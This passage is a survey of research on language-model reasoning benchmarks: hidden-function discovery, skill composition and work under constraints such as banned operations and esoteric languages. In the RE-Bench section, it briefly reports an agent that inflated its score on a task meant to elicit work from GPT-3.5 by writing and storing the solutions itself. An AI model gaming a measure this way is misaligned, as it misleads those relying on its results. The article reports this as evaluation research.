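GPT-4.1 sent only strings whose letters were already in alphabetical order, such as "abc". In these strings, the first letter moves by one, the second by two and the third by three. By its fifth query, the model had concluded that a letter's position in the string decides how far it moves. This rule is false, but no alphabetically ordered string can show that it is:

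| Input | Real output | Output under the false rule |
|---|---|---|
| abc | bdf | bdf |
| cab | fbd | dce |
| zyxw | dbzx | aaaa |

The model wrote the false rule on its scratchpad and kept sending ordered strings. Every answer matched the rule, so the model became more confident, although none of the answers could distinguish its rule from the real one. A single query of two letters in the wrong order, such as "ba", would have shown the mistake.

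On its nineteenth query, the model finally sent a string that was out of order, beginning "zyxw". The answer contradicted the rule, but the model missed the contradiction and kept the rule until its 20 queries ran out.

More capable models can make the same kind of mistake. Another function counts the letters that come later in the alphabet than all their neighbours. GPT-5.1 decided early on that only repetition mattered, not which letters were repeated, so it sent strings made mostly of *a*'s and *b*'s. In a string of only *a*'s and *b*'s, every counted letter is a *b* right after an *a*, unless it comes first. After 100 queries, the model's leading guess was that the function had something to do with "ab".

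Wu and colleagues then tested whether queries helped GPT-4.1 work out the ranking function. With only the samples that came with the task, the model guessed the function correctly in 13 of 200 attempts (6.5%). In ten trials with up to 20 queries each, it could guess in every round, and 4 of its 182 guesses were right (2.2%). To check whether false ideas in the scratchpad were causing the errors, they ran ten more trials without carrying the scratchpad over. Only 1 of 219 guesses was right (0.5%), and the model made that guess before sending any queries. The researchers concluded that the extra data themselves were misleading the model.

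These percentages exaggerate the harm somewhat. A trial ends when the model finds the function, so unsuccessful trials contribute most of the guesses. With the scratchpad, GPT-4.1 found the function in four out of ten trials. But at a 6.5% success rate, 20 independent guesses from the samples alone would include a correct one about 74% of the time. The model would probably have done better to ignore its own queries and keep guessing. More data shouldn't hurt a solver that checks every hypothesis against everything it has seen, so GPT-4.1 evidently wasn't checking its hypotheses this way. The experiment covers only one function and one fairly old model, and nobody seems to have repeated it with a stronger one.

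Tools can also make a model settle on an answer too early. When Zheng and colleagues let models run Python in NewtonBench, GPT-4.1 improved from 5.8% to 18.9%, because it no longer had to do the arithmetic itself. But Gemini 2.5 Flash fell from 50.6% to 40.9%, and GPT-5 fell from 75.9% to 73.3%. The researchers attribute these declines to stronger models using code to fit a formula to the data and stopping once the fit is good enough. A fitting program will find the best constants for any formula, including a wrong one. About 69% of GPT-5-mini's code was for fitting and only 2% for testing hypotheses. The researchers also found that Gemini 2.5 Flash used fewer phrases such as "what if" once it had access to code, but caution that this is only a correlation.

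GPT-4.1 missed the contradiction, but models sometimes notice one and carry on regardless. Yu and colleagues found this in 15.7% of 243 attempts by Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite at NewtonBench tasks. In another 16.9%, the model considered too narrow a range of hypotheses. The most common problem, at 25.1%, was that the model made claims its own data didn't support, for instance by misreading a result.

The researchers built a harness that keeps a record of every hypothesis and the evidence for and against it. Before choosing a new hypothesis, the model writes four candidates and compares them with this record. It must also review the whole record before submitting an answer. With this harness, the model failed to abandon a contradicted hypothesis in 9.5% of attempts, down from 15.7%, and its accuracy rose from 46.6% to 60.9%. Accuracy reached only 49.9% when the model wrote four candidates without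 the record, so a model seems to need both alternatives to consider and a reliable way to reject them.

### Choosing queries, forming hypotheses and writing the answer

A solver has to choose informative queries, think of the right rule and express it correctly. If it fails at any of these, it usually scores zero, so the score doesn't show which step failed. GPT-4.1 sent uninformative queries about ordered strings, and when it finally sent an informative one, it failed to revise its hypothesis.

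Chan and Cotterell used an algorithm, rather than a language model, to choose the queries. For each CodeARC function, they had a language model write about 110 candidate programs, then ran the programs to see where their outputs differed. At each step, the algorithm queried the input whose answer was expected to narrow down the candidates the most.

They tested six fairly small open models, starting with ten examples. Accuracy rose from 11.3% to 33.2% for Olmo3-7B and from 29.9% to 41.5% for Qwen2.5-32B, the largest model, but fell from 26.4% to 22.6% for Ministral-8B. When the algorithm chose queries in other ways, including at random, it reached about the same accuracy but needed more rounds. Most of the improvement in accuracy therefore probably came from considering many programs and discarding those that didn't fit.

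The main obstacle was the models' hypotheses. Even perfectly chosen queries can't help a solver that never thinks of the right function or stops before ruling out the wrong ones. Depending on the model, none of the candidate programs fitted the examples in 13–49% of runs, and the algorithm settled on a wrong program in 34–63%. The models tended to be overconfident, giving most of the probability to one group of programs when others were still plausible, so the algorithm often stopped too early.

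Designing a query can be much harder than picking a number or a string. *RevengeBench* (Rahmani, Dziadzio and colleagues, 2026) hides 75 programs that play five games, including poker and a contest between snakes on a grid. The solver watches a hidden program compete against 20 opponents in each of five rounds. It can't put the program into any situation it likes, but it can write up to five opponents of its own per round to draw out particular behaviour. It then submits a program that should make the same moves as the hidden one.

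The researchers measure how far the program's moves are from the hidden player's, on average, in games that the solver hasn't seen. Betting 90 chips instead of 100 counts as a smaller error than folding. If *D*₀ is the distance for a simple starting program and *D*<sub>min</sub> is the smallest distance in any round, the score is

$$1 - \frac{D_{\min}}{D_0}$$

In the main comparison of twelve models, this ranged from 34% for GPT-oss-120b to 72% for GPT-5.

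Letting models write opponents made little difference for three of the four models tested with and without this option. DeepSeek v4 Pro gained the most, reducing its average distance from 0.26 to 0.20. GPT-5 went from 0.16 to 0.15, and the other two hardly changed on average. GPT-5 wrote a snake that avoided walls and occupied squares, so that it would survive longer and meet the hidden player in more varied situations. GPT-5.4-mini often wrote opponents that did nothing. Even a well-designed opponent had less to add, because ordinary games already showed the solver a good deal of what the hidden players did.

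Some models lost points because their code didn't work. Grok 4.1 Fast submitted at least one program that failed during scoring in 44% of its runs. GPT-oss-120b sometimes repeated the same syntax error until it ran out of steps. Rahmani and colleagues acknowledge that their task combines reasoning, coding, debugging and experimental design, which makes it difficult to attribute a failure to any one of them.

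Separate tests would make this easier. A designer could give every model the same informative examples to see which can find the rule, or describe the rule in words to see which can program it. LLM-SRBench partly separates these skills by supplying the data. *BoxingGym*, a set of ten simulated environments, is meant to evaluate how well a model designs experiments and how well it proposes and revises theories.

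### How old are the results?

The strongest models in most of these studies are now well behind the leaders:

| Benchmark | Who chooses the inputs? | What does the solver submit? | Best published result | Best model tested, or age of models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLM-SRBench | The designers | A formula | 31.5% of rearranged equations, 28.1% of invented ones | Models from 2024 or earlier |
| CodeARC | The solver, after ten examples | A program | 52.7% | o3-mini, early 2025 |
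| ORACLE | The solver | Usually predictions | About 40% on most hard boxes | o3, 2025 |
| NewtonBench | The solver | A formula | 75.9% | GPT-5, 2025 |
| BBQ-Bench | The solver | Predictions | 92.5% | Gemini 3 Pro, late 2025 |
| RevengeBench | Partly the solver, by writing opponents | A program | 72% of the distance closed | GPT-5, 2025, though the study includes newer models |

The scores in the table aren't comparable because the tasks and marking methods differ so much. Even Chan and Cotterell's November 2026 paper uses small models from 2024 and 2025, partly because their method needs word-by-word probabilities, which companies may not provide for commercial models.

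In November 2026, Yu and colleagues reported that Muse-Glimmer-30B scored 66.5% on NewtonBench with a simple harness and 72.1% with their own. The first score is about the same as Gemini 2.5 Pro's 65.4% in 2025, although the two studies set up the tests differently. On the most heavily altered laws inside the most complicated systems, Muse-Glimmer-30B scored only 12.5% with the simple harness and 16.7% with the new one.

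The main scores in RevengeBench also understate what some models could do at the time. GPT-5.5's average distance was 0.15 with the basic harness and low reasoning effort. It fell to 0.12 with Codex, OpenAI's own coding harness, and to 0.08 when the researchers also raised the reasoning effort. The strongest models of late 2026 would probably do even better, given GPT-6 Astra's almost perfect score on the ARC-AGI-3 games, which also have hidden rules.

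## Do tasks built from known parts test more than recall of the parts?

Tasks built from known parts can test more than recall, because small language models that know every part often can't chain two of them together. Some practice at chaining raises scores a lot, but researchers disagree about whether it teaches a general ability. Some of these tasks are also less novel than they look, because different sequences of parts can do exactly the same thing.

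### Why counting sequences overstates novelty

A designer can arrange *k* primitives in *k^d* sequences of length *d*, so ten primitives give a million sequences of six steps. *Can Language Models Compose Skills In-Context?* (2025) argues that because the number of combinations grows exponentially, a system can't learn each one from scratch and has to learn the simple tasks and how to combine them. The designer therefore trains a model on some sequences, or shows it examples of them, and tests it on others.

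Take four operations on a list of numbers: reverse it, sort it in ascending order, double every number, and drop the first item. There are 4² = 16 sequences of two, but they compute only 12 different functions:

| Sequences | What they do | Result for 3, 1, 2 |
|---|---|---|
| reverse, reverse | Nothing | 3, 1, 2 |
| reverse, sort; sort, sort | Sort | 1, 2, 3 |
| reverse, double; double, reverse | Reverse and double | 4, 2, 6 |
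| sort, double; double, sort | Sort and double | 2, 4, 6 |
| drop, double; double, drop | Drop the first item and double the rest | 2, 4 |
| double, double | Multiply by four | 12, 4, 8 |
| sort, reverse | Sort in descending order | 3, 2, 1 |
| sort, drop | Sort and remove the smallest | 2, 3 |
| drop, sort | Remove the first item and sort the rest | 1, 2 |
| reverse, drop | Reverse and remove what was the last item | 1, 3 |
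| drop, reverse | Remove the first item and reverse the rest | 2, 1 |
| drop, drop | Remove the first two items | 2 |

Three of the four coincidences arise because doubling changes neither the order of the numbers nor which of them is larger, so it can come before or after any other step. The fourth arises because sorting gives the same result whatever order the list was in. Two of the 12 functions need fewer than two steps (doing nothing needs none, and sorting needs one), which leaves ten that need two. The gap is wider with three steps, where the 64 sequences compute 30 functions and only 22 of those need all three steps.

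These coincidences can inflate a score. Eight of the 16 sequences compute the same function as another sequence, so if the designer holds out one sequence at random, there is a 50% chance that the model has already trained on its function. A solver that always carried out the two steps in the wrong order would still be right on 10 of the 16.

To avoid this, the designer can run every sequence on many varied lists, group the sequences whose outputs always match, and keep each group together on one side of the split. The lists have to be varied because different sequences can give the same output on some lists. For example, "sort, drop" and "drop, sort" give the same result on any list that is already sorted.

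The designer also has to decide how the test should differ from the training examples. In a test of *held-out combinations*, the model might train on "sort, reverse" and "drop, sort" and then be tested on "drop, reverse". Both operations appeared in those positions during training, but never together. In a test of *greater length*, the model might train on sequences of two operations and be tested on sequences of five. In a test of *a part in a new role*, "drop" could appear only by itself in training and then in the middle of a sequence in the test.

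### SCAN and COGS

The best-known early tests of this kind used language. *Generalization without Systematicity* (Lake and Baroni, 2017) introduced SCAN, a test in which a neural network translates commands into actions. "Jump twice" means JUMP JUMP, and "jump left" means turn left, then JUMP. Thirteen words combine to form 20,910 commands. The networks had no other training, so the researchers knew exactly what each one had seen.

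When Lake and Baroni held out a random fifth of the commands, the best network got 99.8% of them right. When they trained on commands that take up to 22 actions and tested on those that take 24 to 48, the best network got 20.8% right. In the hardest test, the training data included "jump" only by itself, along with every use of "walk", "run" and "look". The best network then got 1.2% right on commands such as "jump twice".

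Accuracy on the same test with "turn left" was 90.3%. The networks had already been trained on other commands that include the action of turning left, such as "walk left", which showed how it fits into longer sequences. Even so, they hadn't learned a consistent rule. One network could do "jump right and turn left twice" but not "jump right and turn left". Fixing the problem with "jump" also took many examples. Accuracy on new commands was 38.3% after eight different composed examples and 88.4% after 32.

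*COGS* (Kim and Linzen, 2020) tested networks on translating sentences closer to ordinary English into logical formulas. In training, "hedgehog" appeared only as the subject of a sentence, and in the test it appeared as the object. The test sentences also nested phrases more deeply than the training sentences did. The networks scored 96–99% on new sentences of familiar kinds and 16–35% on kinds held out of training. Their lowest scores, at or near zero, were on sentences with new structures.

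Some of this failure had little to do with meaning. *ReCOGS* (2023) found that three incidental details of how COGS writes its formulas strongly affected the scores. *Compositional generalization in semantic parsing with pretrained transformers* (Orhan, 2021) found that models first trained on other text did significantly better on both benchmarks, even when that text was all computer code or contained no English.

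General training makes the results harder to interpret, though. A model trained on much of the internet has seen "hedgehog" as an object many times, so the designer is no longer holding that use out of training. *The Validity of Evaluation Results* (2023) tested this by replacing the words with ones the models had not seen. Accuracy fell drastically for models with general training but stayed about the same for models without it.

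### Teaching a model new functions first

Researchers can regain some of that control by teaching a language model functions under names it can't recognise. Treutlein and colleagues did this in *Connecting the Dots* (2024) with GPT-3.5 and 19 simple functions, such as *x* + 14. Each function had a random six-letter name, and each training example gave one input and its output but not the function's definition.

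Afterwards, the model could write correct definitions for most of the functions, though it had trouble with the more complicated ones. It could also invert them, working out the input from the output, but it was much worse at composing them. The researchers had trained it on combined examples for eight of the functions, and then asked it to compose the other 11. It beat the baseline by only 6%, compared with 20% when it had to add or subtract functions. It also had to answer without writing out intermediate steps, which makes composition much harder because the second function needs the first one's output.

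In *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025) let the model write out its reasoning. They taught Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model, 25 string functions with names like "func_16". One removes repeated letters, and another puts quotation marks around every character. They then split the functions into two sets, trained the model further on one set, and tested it on compositions of functions from the other. The model had to predict the output without writing code.

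They compared two ways of training a model. In *fine-tuning*, the model learns to imitate correct worked solutions. In *reinforcement learning*, the model tries problems itself, and training makes whatever led to a right answer more likely.

| Further training | Two functions | Three functions |
|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning on single functions | Under 25% | Near 0% |
| Fine-tuning on pairs | 15% | At most 2.6% |
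| Reinforcement learning on pairs | 64% | 27% |

The first row shows that knowing the parts isn't enough. That model got about 90% of single functions right. If its mistakes had been independent, it would have got about 81% of the pairs right (0.9 × 0.9) and 73% of the triples. Reinforcement learning on pairs also helped with longer sequences, raising accuracy on four functions from 1% to 15%.

Yuan and colleagues conclude that the model learned a new skill. They used another model to sort its mistakes on three functions. Before practising on pairs, the model ignored the composition more than half the time, for example by analysing only one of the functions. Afterwards it never ignored the composition, and most of its remaining mistakes were in working out a single function.

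That first kind of mistake is odd for a model that has read a lot of Python, where nested function calls are common. The earlier training had used only single functions, so it may have taught the model to stop after one. If so, some of the improvement from training on pairs came from undoing that habit rather than from learning to compose functions.

### Chaining two methods or merging them

In *OMEGA*, Sun, Hu and colleagues (2025) got much less encouraging results with mathematics. They generated problems from 40 templates, trained small models with reinforcement learning, and tested three kinds of generalisation.

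*Exploratory* problems are harder cases of a familiar kind. A model might learn to count the rectangles inside an eight-sided figure and then be tested on a twelve-sided one. Training helped on these problems, although the gains shrank as they got harder.

*Compositional* problems need two skills that the model practised separately. For example, it might learn to find the greatest common divisor of two whole numbers and the roots of a polynomial, and then have to find the greatest common divisor of two polynomials:

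$$x^5 + x^3 - x^2 - 1 = (x^3 - 1)(x^2 + 1)$$

$$x^4 - 3x^2 - 4 = (x^2 - 4)(x^2 + 1)$$

The answer is *x*² + 1. Practice on the two separate skills didn't improve the model's score on the combined problems, and for most other pairs of skills it added only a few percentage points.

*Transformative* problems look familiar but need a different method. For example, in training, the model counts the five-letter words it can make from three *c*'s, two *a*'s and two *t*'s by going through the cases. In the test, it has *n* − 1 copies of each of three letters and must count the words of length *n*. Going through the cases is impractical, but there are 3*ⁿ* possible words, and only the three that repeat a single letter can't be made, so the answer is 3*ⁿ* − 3. After training, accuracy on transformative problems mostly stayed near zero. On one type, about the rank of a matrix, it fell from 70% to 40%,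 presumably because training had made the model more likely to use the usual method.

Yuan and colleagues think OMEGA's models did badly at composition because they were trained on the skills only separately. This is plausible, since their own model also failed after training on single functions. But in a string composition the solver is given the functions and their order, whereas in the polynomial problem it has to see that polynomials have common factors just as whole numbers do. Sun and colleagues also excluded problems that a solver could finish by using one skill after the other.

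*RL Grokking Recipe* (2025) makes a similar distinction. Before reinforcement learning, a model could write almost none of the programs that needed an unseen combination of features, such as a box that both rotates and moves. Afterwards, it could write 60–70% of them. The paper's explanation is that a programmer can merge two pieces of a simulation without inventing a new line of reasoning. The success rate on its transformative problems stayed near zero, as in OMEGA.

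### Does practice teach a general ability?

Studies from 2026 mostly found that models need to practise whole combinations. *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) used tasks such as inserting and deleting items in a list. Practising single operations did little to improve performance on sequences of mixed operations, but practising the sequences also improved performance on single operations. In *From Reasoning Traces to Reusable Modules* (2026), models trained only on chains of three functions could also carry out the individual functions. *Composition-RL* (2026) joined existing problems in pairs, so that the second needed the answer to the first. Training on these pairs raised a 4-billion-parameter model's accuracy on chains of three problems from 40.3% to 69.4%.

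It is less clear whether practice teaches the model to combine whatever it knows or just gets it used to the problems that one generator produces. Anyone with the generator can make millions of practice problems, so a high score alone can't distinguish between these explanations. Three controls help to tell them apart.

The first way to test more than recall is to use fresh primitives. Yuan and colleagues tested compositions using functions that were absent from the practice on pairs, so the model couldn't have memorised particular combinations. But every problem still had the same form. Their better evidence comes from Countdown, a puzzle in which the solver combines given numbers to reach a target. With 3, 5 and 7 and a target of 22, for example, the answer is 3 × 5 + 7. A model that knew the basics of Countdown solved 17% of the three-number puzzles. With no further Countdown training,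 it solved about 20% after practice on single string functions and 35% after practice that included pairs.

Practice on strings must have taught the model something general that carried over to arithmetic. The transfer was limited, since accuracy with four numbers was only about 6%. The practice didn't help a model that hadn't learned the basics of Countdown.

Krishnamurthy, Huang and Rajaraman (2026), in *Select and Improve*, are more sceptical that reinforcement learning creates new methods. They gave a small model arithmetic problems in which unfamiliar symbols stood for the numbers. In some problems the model had to find the result of a series of steps, and in others it was given the result and had to find the starting number. On longer problems, models that had learned only to work forwards levelled off at about 60%, and those that had learned only to work backwards at about 50%. A model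 that had seen both methods learned when to use each, and reached at least 95%. The researchers never saw a new method appear. But their model had seen chains of two to five steps before reinforcement learning began, so the experiment can't show whether a model could learn to chain steps for the first time.

The second control is to show that the model has mastered each part alone. Without this, a low score on the combination may only mean that one part is too hard. In OMEGA, training raised accuracy on one skill, matching patterns of letters, from 6% to 22%. A model that fails four times in five at a skill would fail at most combinations that include it, however good it was at combining. If a model gets the parts right with probabilities *p*₁ to *p_d*, and its mistakes are independent, a reasonable expectation for the whole sequence is

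$$p_1 \times p_2 \times \cdots \times p_d$$

A score on combined tasks far below what the scores on the separate parts predict suggests a problem with composition. In *ATOM-Bench* (2026), a test for robots, the best system scored 83.3% on the separate skills with one robot arm but completed only 15.8% of the combined tasks. At 83.3% per step, a task would need about ten steps for ordinary mistakes alone to reduce success to 15.8%.

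Even this comparison can mislead, because a part may be harder inside a sequence than alone. A function that puts quotation marks around every character turns "abc" into a string of nine characters, and applying it again gives 27. A model reliable on three characters may make mistakes on 27, which would look like a failure to compose. He and colleagues give a similar explanation for their results. Designers should therefore test each part on the inputs it will receive in the sequence.

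The third control is matched difficulty. Longer sequences give a model more chances to make a mistake, so a fall in accuracy from two steps to five doesn't show that new combinations are a problem. A fairer test compares held-out sequences with practised ones of the same length, though even these may differ in difficulty. In *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?*, Park, Kaur and Arora (2025) say that researchers often confuse composition with the ability to handle longer problems. In their Countdown experiments, models learned balanced expressions, such as (*a* + *b*) × (*c* + *d*), before lopsided ones, such as *a* − (*b* × (*c* + *d*)), though both use four numbers. The models also solved puzzles whose expressions had a shape they had not met in training, which is better evidence of composition than a good score on longer puzzles would be.

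No study here applies all three controls to a leading model. Most use open models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters, because researchers need to decide what the model learns and when. The results explain how composition can fail, but they are a poor guide to how often it fails in the best models of late 2026.

An agent that can run code can also solve many of these tasks trivially. If it knows the definitions, it can compute any sequence of Yuan and colleagues' functions with one line of Python. The designer could instead show only inputs and outputs and ask for the sequence, but this may still be easy. In the list example, the single query "3, 1, 2" is enough to distinguish all 12 functions. With 25 known functions there are 390,625 sequences of four, which a program can probably check within minutes. The task becomes hard again if the agent also has to discover the primitives, or if, as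 with the polynomials, running one known method after another doesn't give the answer.

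## What changes when a familiar task must be done with unfamiliar tools?

An agent that loses its usual tools can often rebuild them from what is left and work much as before. In early 2026, GPT-5.4 solved at most 11% of a set of simple programming problems in each of five obscure languages when it had to write the programs directly. When it could also run its own code, it solved almost all of the same problems in four of those languages, often by writing Python programs that generated the obscure code. A low score on a constrained task can therefore have several causes, and the score depends heavily on what the constraint removed.

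### Five kinds of constraint

| Constraint | Example | What the solver can still use |
|---|---|---|
| Banned operation | Train a network without division | Other arithmetic that gives the same result |
| Banned technique | Find repeated numbers in a list without sorting it | Any other method |
| Missing library | Train a network without PyTorch | The same method, written out in full |
| Obscure language | Sort a list in a language with eight commands | The same method, if the solver can express it |
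| Tight compute budget | Choose settings for a large training run after trying only small ones | The usual tools, but on a smaller scale |

A missing library is often the mildest of these constraints. Suppose a network with one weight, *w*, predicts *wx*. When *w* is 1 and the input *x* is 2, it predicts 2, but the right answer *y* is 6. PyTorch would automatically calculate how the squared error changes with *w*, but the solver can do it with one line of school calculus: 2(*wx* − *y*)*x* = −16. Moving *w* a tenth of that amount in the opposite direction gives 2.6, which improves the prediction to 5.2. Real networks have many more weights, but "neural network from scratch" tutorials are popular, so a model may have memorized how to train one without a library too.

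A designer can make a task with banned techniques harder by adding the bans one at a time, each on the technique the solver has just used. To check whether a list contains a repeated number, most programmers would store the numbers in a set and check each new one against it. If the designer bans sets, the solver can sort the list and compare neighbours. If the designer also bans sorting, it can compare every pair with two nested loops. If nested loops are banned too, it could use the binary digits of one very large number to record which values have appeared. Each answer is less common than the last, although all four are known. But two models that start with different answers will get different bans, which makes their scores harder to compare.

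A tight compute budget limits experiments without removing any tools. In one task from METR's *RE-Bench* (2024), a set of seven machine-learning engineering tasks, the solver must find the best size and training length for a language model trained with a given amount of compute. The solver may only run experiments that use up to a fiftieth of that amount, so it has to find a trend among small models and extend it.

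### Dividing without division

Suppose the rules forbid division and the solver needs 1/3. If it knows this beforehand, it can simply type 0.333333. But a neural network often has to divide by numbers that it calculates along the way, so the solver needs a procedure. One is to start with a rough guess *x* and repeatedly replace it with

$$x(2 - 3x)$$

which uses only multiplication and subtraction. Starting from 0.3, this gives 0.33, then 0.3333, then 0.33333333. The number of correct digits doubles each time because

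$$1 - 3\,x(2-3x) = (1-3x)^2$$

The quantity 1 − 3*x* measures how far the guess is from 1/3. It starts at 0.1, and each step squares it, giving 0.01, 0.0001 and 0.00000001.

Replacing the 3 with any positive number *a* gives 1/*a*, but only if the first guess is between 0 and 2/*a*. Starting from 1 in the example gives −1, −5 and −85, which move further and further from 1/3. The solver therefore needs some idea of how large *a* can be. If *a* can be anything from 1 to 100, a first guess of 0.01 always works, but when *a* is 1 it takes 11 steps to get within a millionth of the answer. A solver that copied the formula without understanding it could easily miss the limit on the first guess.

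The rule is an application of Newton's method, which numerical analysis courses teach, and some computer hardware uses it for division. A model that uses the rule may just be recalling a different tutorial, so a ban can make a task harder without requiring a newer method. The ban still tests whether the model can identify the need for a substitute, find one and make it work with the rest of the program.

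Exponentials have a similar substitute. To estimate *eˣ*, the solver can calculate 1 + *x*/1024 and square the result ten times. For *x* = 1 this gives 2.717, compared with the true value of 2.718. The solver can type in the constant 1/1024 as a decimal, so this needs no division either.

### A language model without the usual parts

In RE-Bench's *restricted architecture* task, the solver has to build a *masked language model*, which predicts words that have been hidden in a text. According to METR, the solver can use only a limited set of PyTorch operations, which excludes division and exponentiation. Liu, Pei and colleagues (2026), in *The Last Human-Written Paper*, add that the ready-made functions for one-dimensional convolution, softmax and normalisation are also unavailable.

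These bans rule out the standard design. Most current language models use *attention*, which decides how much each word should influence another. It gives every word a score *s*, then uses the softmax function to turn the scores into weights that add up to 1:

$$w_i = \frac{e^{s_i}}{\sum_j e^{s_j}}$$

Softmax turns scores of 2, 1 and 0, for example, into weights of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. It takes the exponential of each score and divides it by the sum of all the exponentials. Normalisation layers, which keep the numbers inside a network from growing or shrinking too much, usually use division too.

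The official solution does not use attention. It starts from tables of how often pairs of words occur together and adds a convolution, which combines each word with its neighbours. The task bans the library's convolution function, but a convolution consists of multiplications and additions, so the solver can still build one by laying out overlapping stretches of text and multiplying them by learned weights.

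The score is log(loss − 1.5), and lower is better. The loss measures how little probability the model gives to the right words. METR's starting model has a loss of 7.64, which corresponds to giving the right word a probability of about 1 in 2,000, and it scores 1.81. The official solution has a loss of 4.6, or about 1 in 100, and it scores 1.13. Liu and colleagues report that the tables of word pairs score about 1.43 without any training, so simple counting gets a solver more than halfway from the starting score to the official one.

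Liu and colleagues gave this task to Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. In one condition, the agent had a write-up of the official solution. In the other, it had the same information in a longer, structured form, plus records of earlier agents' attempts.

| Agent | With the write-up | With records of earlier attempts too |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 1.03 | 0.73 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.69 | 1.02 |

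All four runs beat the official solution. The best one used a *dilated* convolution, an established technique that the write-up didn't mention. It skips over some neighbouring words to reach more distant ones. The Sonnet 4.6 agent with the longer records spent much of its time on alternatives drawn from them, including a form of attention that replaces the exponential with a simpler function. None of these did better than the basic convolution.

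Each condition had only one run, so the reversal between the two models could be due to chance. Every agent had read the official solution, so the experiment can't show whether any of them would have found a permitted design without it.

Stanford AIMS Lab's *RE-Bench* table, which uses METR's logs, lists a success rate of 97% for Claude Opus 4.6 over all seven tasks, compared with 45% for Sonnet 4.5. This suggests indirectly that Opus 4.6 usually succeeded on the restricted task, because a model that always failed one task couldn't score above 86% if the runs were spread evenly.

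Agents can also work around a constraint. In another RE-Bench task, the agent has to get GPT-3.5, a much weaker model, to solve programming problems in Rust. One agent in Liu and colleagues' study spent hours adjusting its instructions to GPT-3.5, but its score levelled off at 39 of 165 problems. It then began writing solutions itself and storing them where its program would find them. After 45 minutes its score was 68, but the gain didn't come from getting better work out of GPT-3.5.

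### Simple problems in strange languages

*EsoLang-Bench* (Sharma and Chopra, 2026) contains 80 ordinary programming problems, from adding two numbers to finding the longest increasing sequence in a list, to be solved in five *esoteric languages*, which people mostly invent as jokes or puzzles. All five can express any computation, so every problem has a solution in each language.

The *EsoLang-Bench* website, which describes the first version from March 2026, compares scores of 85–95% on standard benchmarks with 0–11% on the esoteric tasks, but these scores came from different problems. For the May 2026 version, Sharma and Chopra also tested models on the benchmark's 80 problems in Python and JavaScript, and the top models solved all of them.

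| Language | What a program consists of | Public repositories | Most problems solved by any model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Python | Ordinary code | 684,596 | 80 of 80 |
| Brainfuck | Eight symbols that change numbers on a tape | 2,028 | 5 of 80 |
| Whitespace | Only spaces, tabs and line breaks | 125 | 0 of 80 |
| Befunge-98 | A grid of characters that the computer can read in any direction | 86 | 9 of 80 |
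| Unlambda | Functions applied to other functions | 25 | 1 of 80 |
| Shakespeare | The script of a play | 11 | 2 of 80 |

The models had the language's documentation. In the most successful setup, they also received feedback on what their program did wrong and could revise it up to five times. Even so, they solved only problems from the easiest quarter. Giving them three worked examples raised the average by just 0.8 percentage points.

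Brainfuck shows why a trivial problem can become hard. Its memory is a row of cells, each holding a number from 0 to 255, and a pointer marks the current cell. The symbols `>` and `<` move the pointer, `+` and `-` change the current cell by one, and square brackets repeat whatever is between them until the current cell is zero. The program `[->+<]` adds the current cell to the one on its right. If the cells contain 3 and 4, the loop runs three times, each time subtracting one from the first cell and adding one to the second, which leaves 0 and 7.

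This fails when a sum exceeds 255, because the cell then returns to 0 and continues from there, so adding 200 and 100 gives 44. Cells also can't hold negative numbers, and the program receives the character "5" as its code number, 53. To add −45 and 1,200, a program has to read each digit separately, store the signs, decide whether to add or subtract, carry or borrow between digits, and print the result one character at a time.

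The models' Brainfuck programs usually ran but gave wrong answers. Their Whitespace programs never ran, because the models included visible characters. GPT-5.4 was told explicitly to use only spaces, tabs and line breaks, but it still wrapped its program in the formatting that chatbots use to display code and added an introduction in English.

Sharma and Chopra concluded that the models lacked familiarity with the languages, and that better ways of revising a program would not make up for it. Their follow-up study a few months later gives good reason to doubt this.

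### Agents that write programs to write programs

Sharma, Thorat and Chopra (2026), in *Frontier Coding Agents Use Metaprogramming to Adapt to Unfamiliar Programming Languages*, gave the same problems to six agents in June 2026. They left out Unlambda because its programs ran too slowly. Each agent could edit files, use a command line and test its programs any number of times. It solved a problem if one of its three submissions passed all six hidden tests. It worked through all 80 problems in order and kept its files from one to the next.

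| Agent | Whitespace | Shakespeare | Befunge-98 | Brainfuck | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 80 | 80 | 80 | 79 | 99.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 80 | 70 | 64 | 64 | 86.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 80 | 56 | 64 | 12 | 66.3% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 71 | 17 | 11 | 5 | 32.5% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 65 | 6 | 4 | 4 | 24.7% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 25 | 2 | 5 | 4 | 11.3% |

The agents' scores differed much more here than on SWE-bench Verified, where all six scored between 73% and 80%. Luck explains little of the spread in scores here, since repeating a session never changed a result by more than two problems.

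The strongest agents often wrote Python programs that generated Brainfuck or Befunge-98 code, a strategy known as *metaprogramming*. Opus 4.6 wrote its first three Brainfuck programs directly. The fourth problem was to add two whole numbers, and the 1,884-character program it wrote directly failed. Without anyone suggesting it, Opus 4.6 then wrote a Python program that generated 24,500 characters of Brainfuck, which passed.

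The Python program takes over the bookkeeping. Suppose it has a function `add(2, 7)`, meaning "add cell 2 to cell 7". With the pointer at cell 0, the function prints

`>>[->>>>>+<<<<<]`

If the agent later decides to keep the total in cell 9, it changes the 7 to a 9 and the Python code generates the right number of arrows. Someone editing the Brainfuck by hand would have to change both long runs of arrows, and one miscount would make the rest of the program use the wrong cells.

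The agent can also build larger functions out of smaller ones and reuse them. In a separate session with looser rules, Opus 4.6 had to compute the least common multiple of two numbers. It already had code for multiplication and the greatest common divisor, so it planned to divide one number by that divisor and multiply the result by the other number. After the first few problems, its tools were much closer to an ordinary programming language.

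To find out how much this strategy mattered, Sharma and colleagues forbade it for the two best agents. They also varied the language in which the agents could write their generators:

| How the agent had to produce Brainfuck | Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|
| With a Python program | 64 of 80 | 79 of 80 |
| With a JavaScript program | 63 of 80 | 77 of 80 |
| With a Rust program | 55 of 80 | 79 of 80 |
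| Directly | 27 of 80 | 29 of 80 |

Scores in Befunge-98 also fell sharply without generators. The agents evidently needed some familiar language to work in, though not necessarily Python. However, the researchers enforced the ban by taking away the command line, so some of the drop may come from losing its other uses, such as running a large batch of tests at once.

### Advice and ready-made tools

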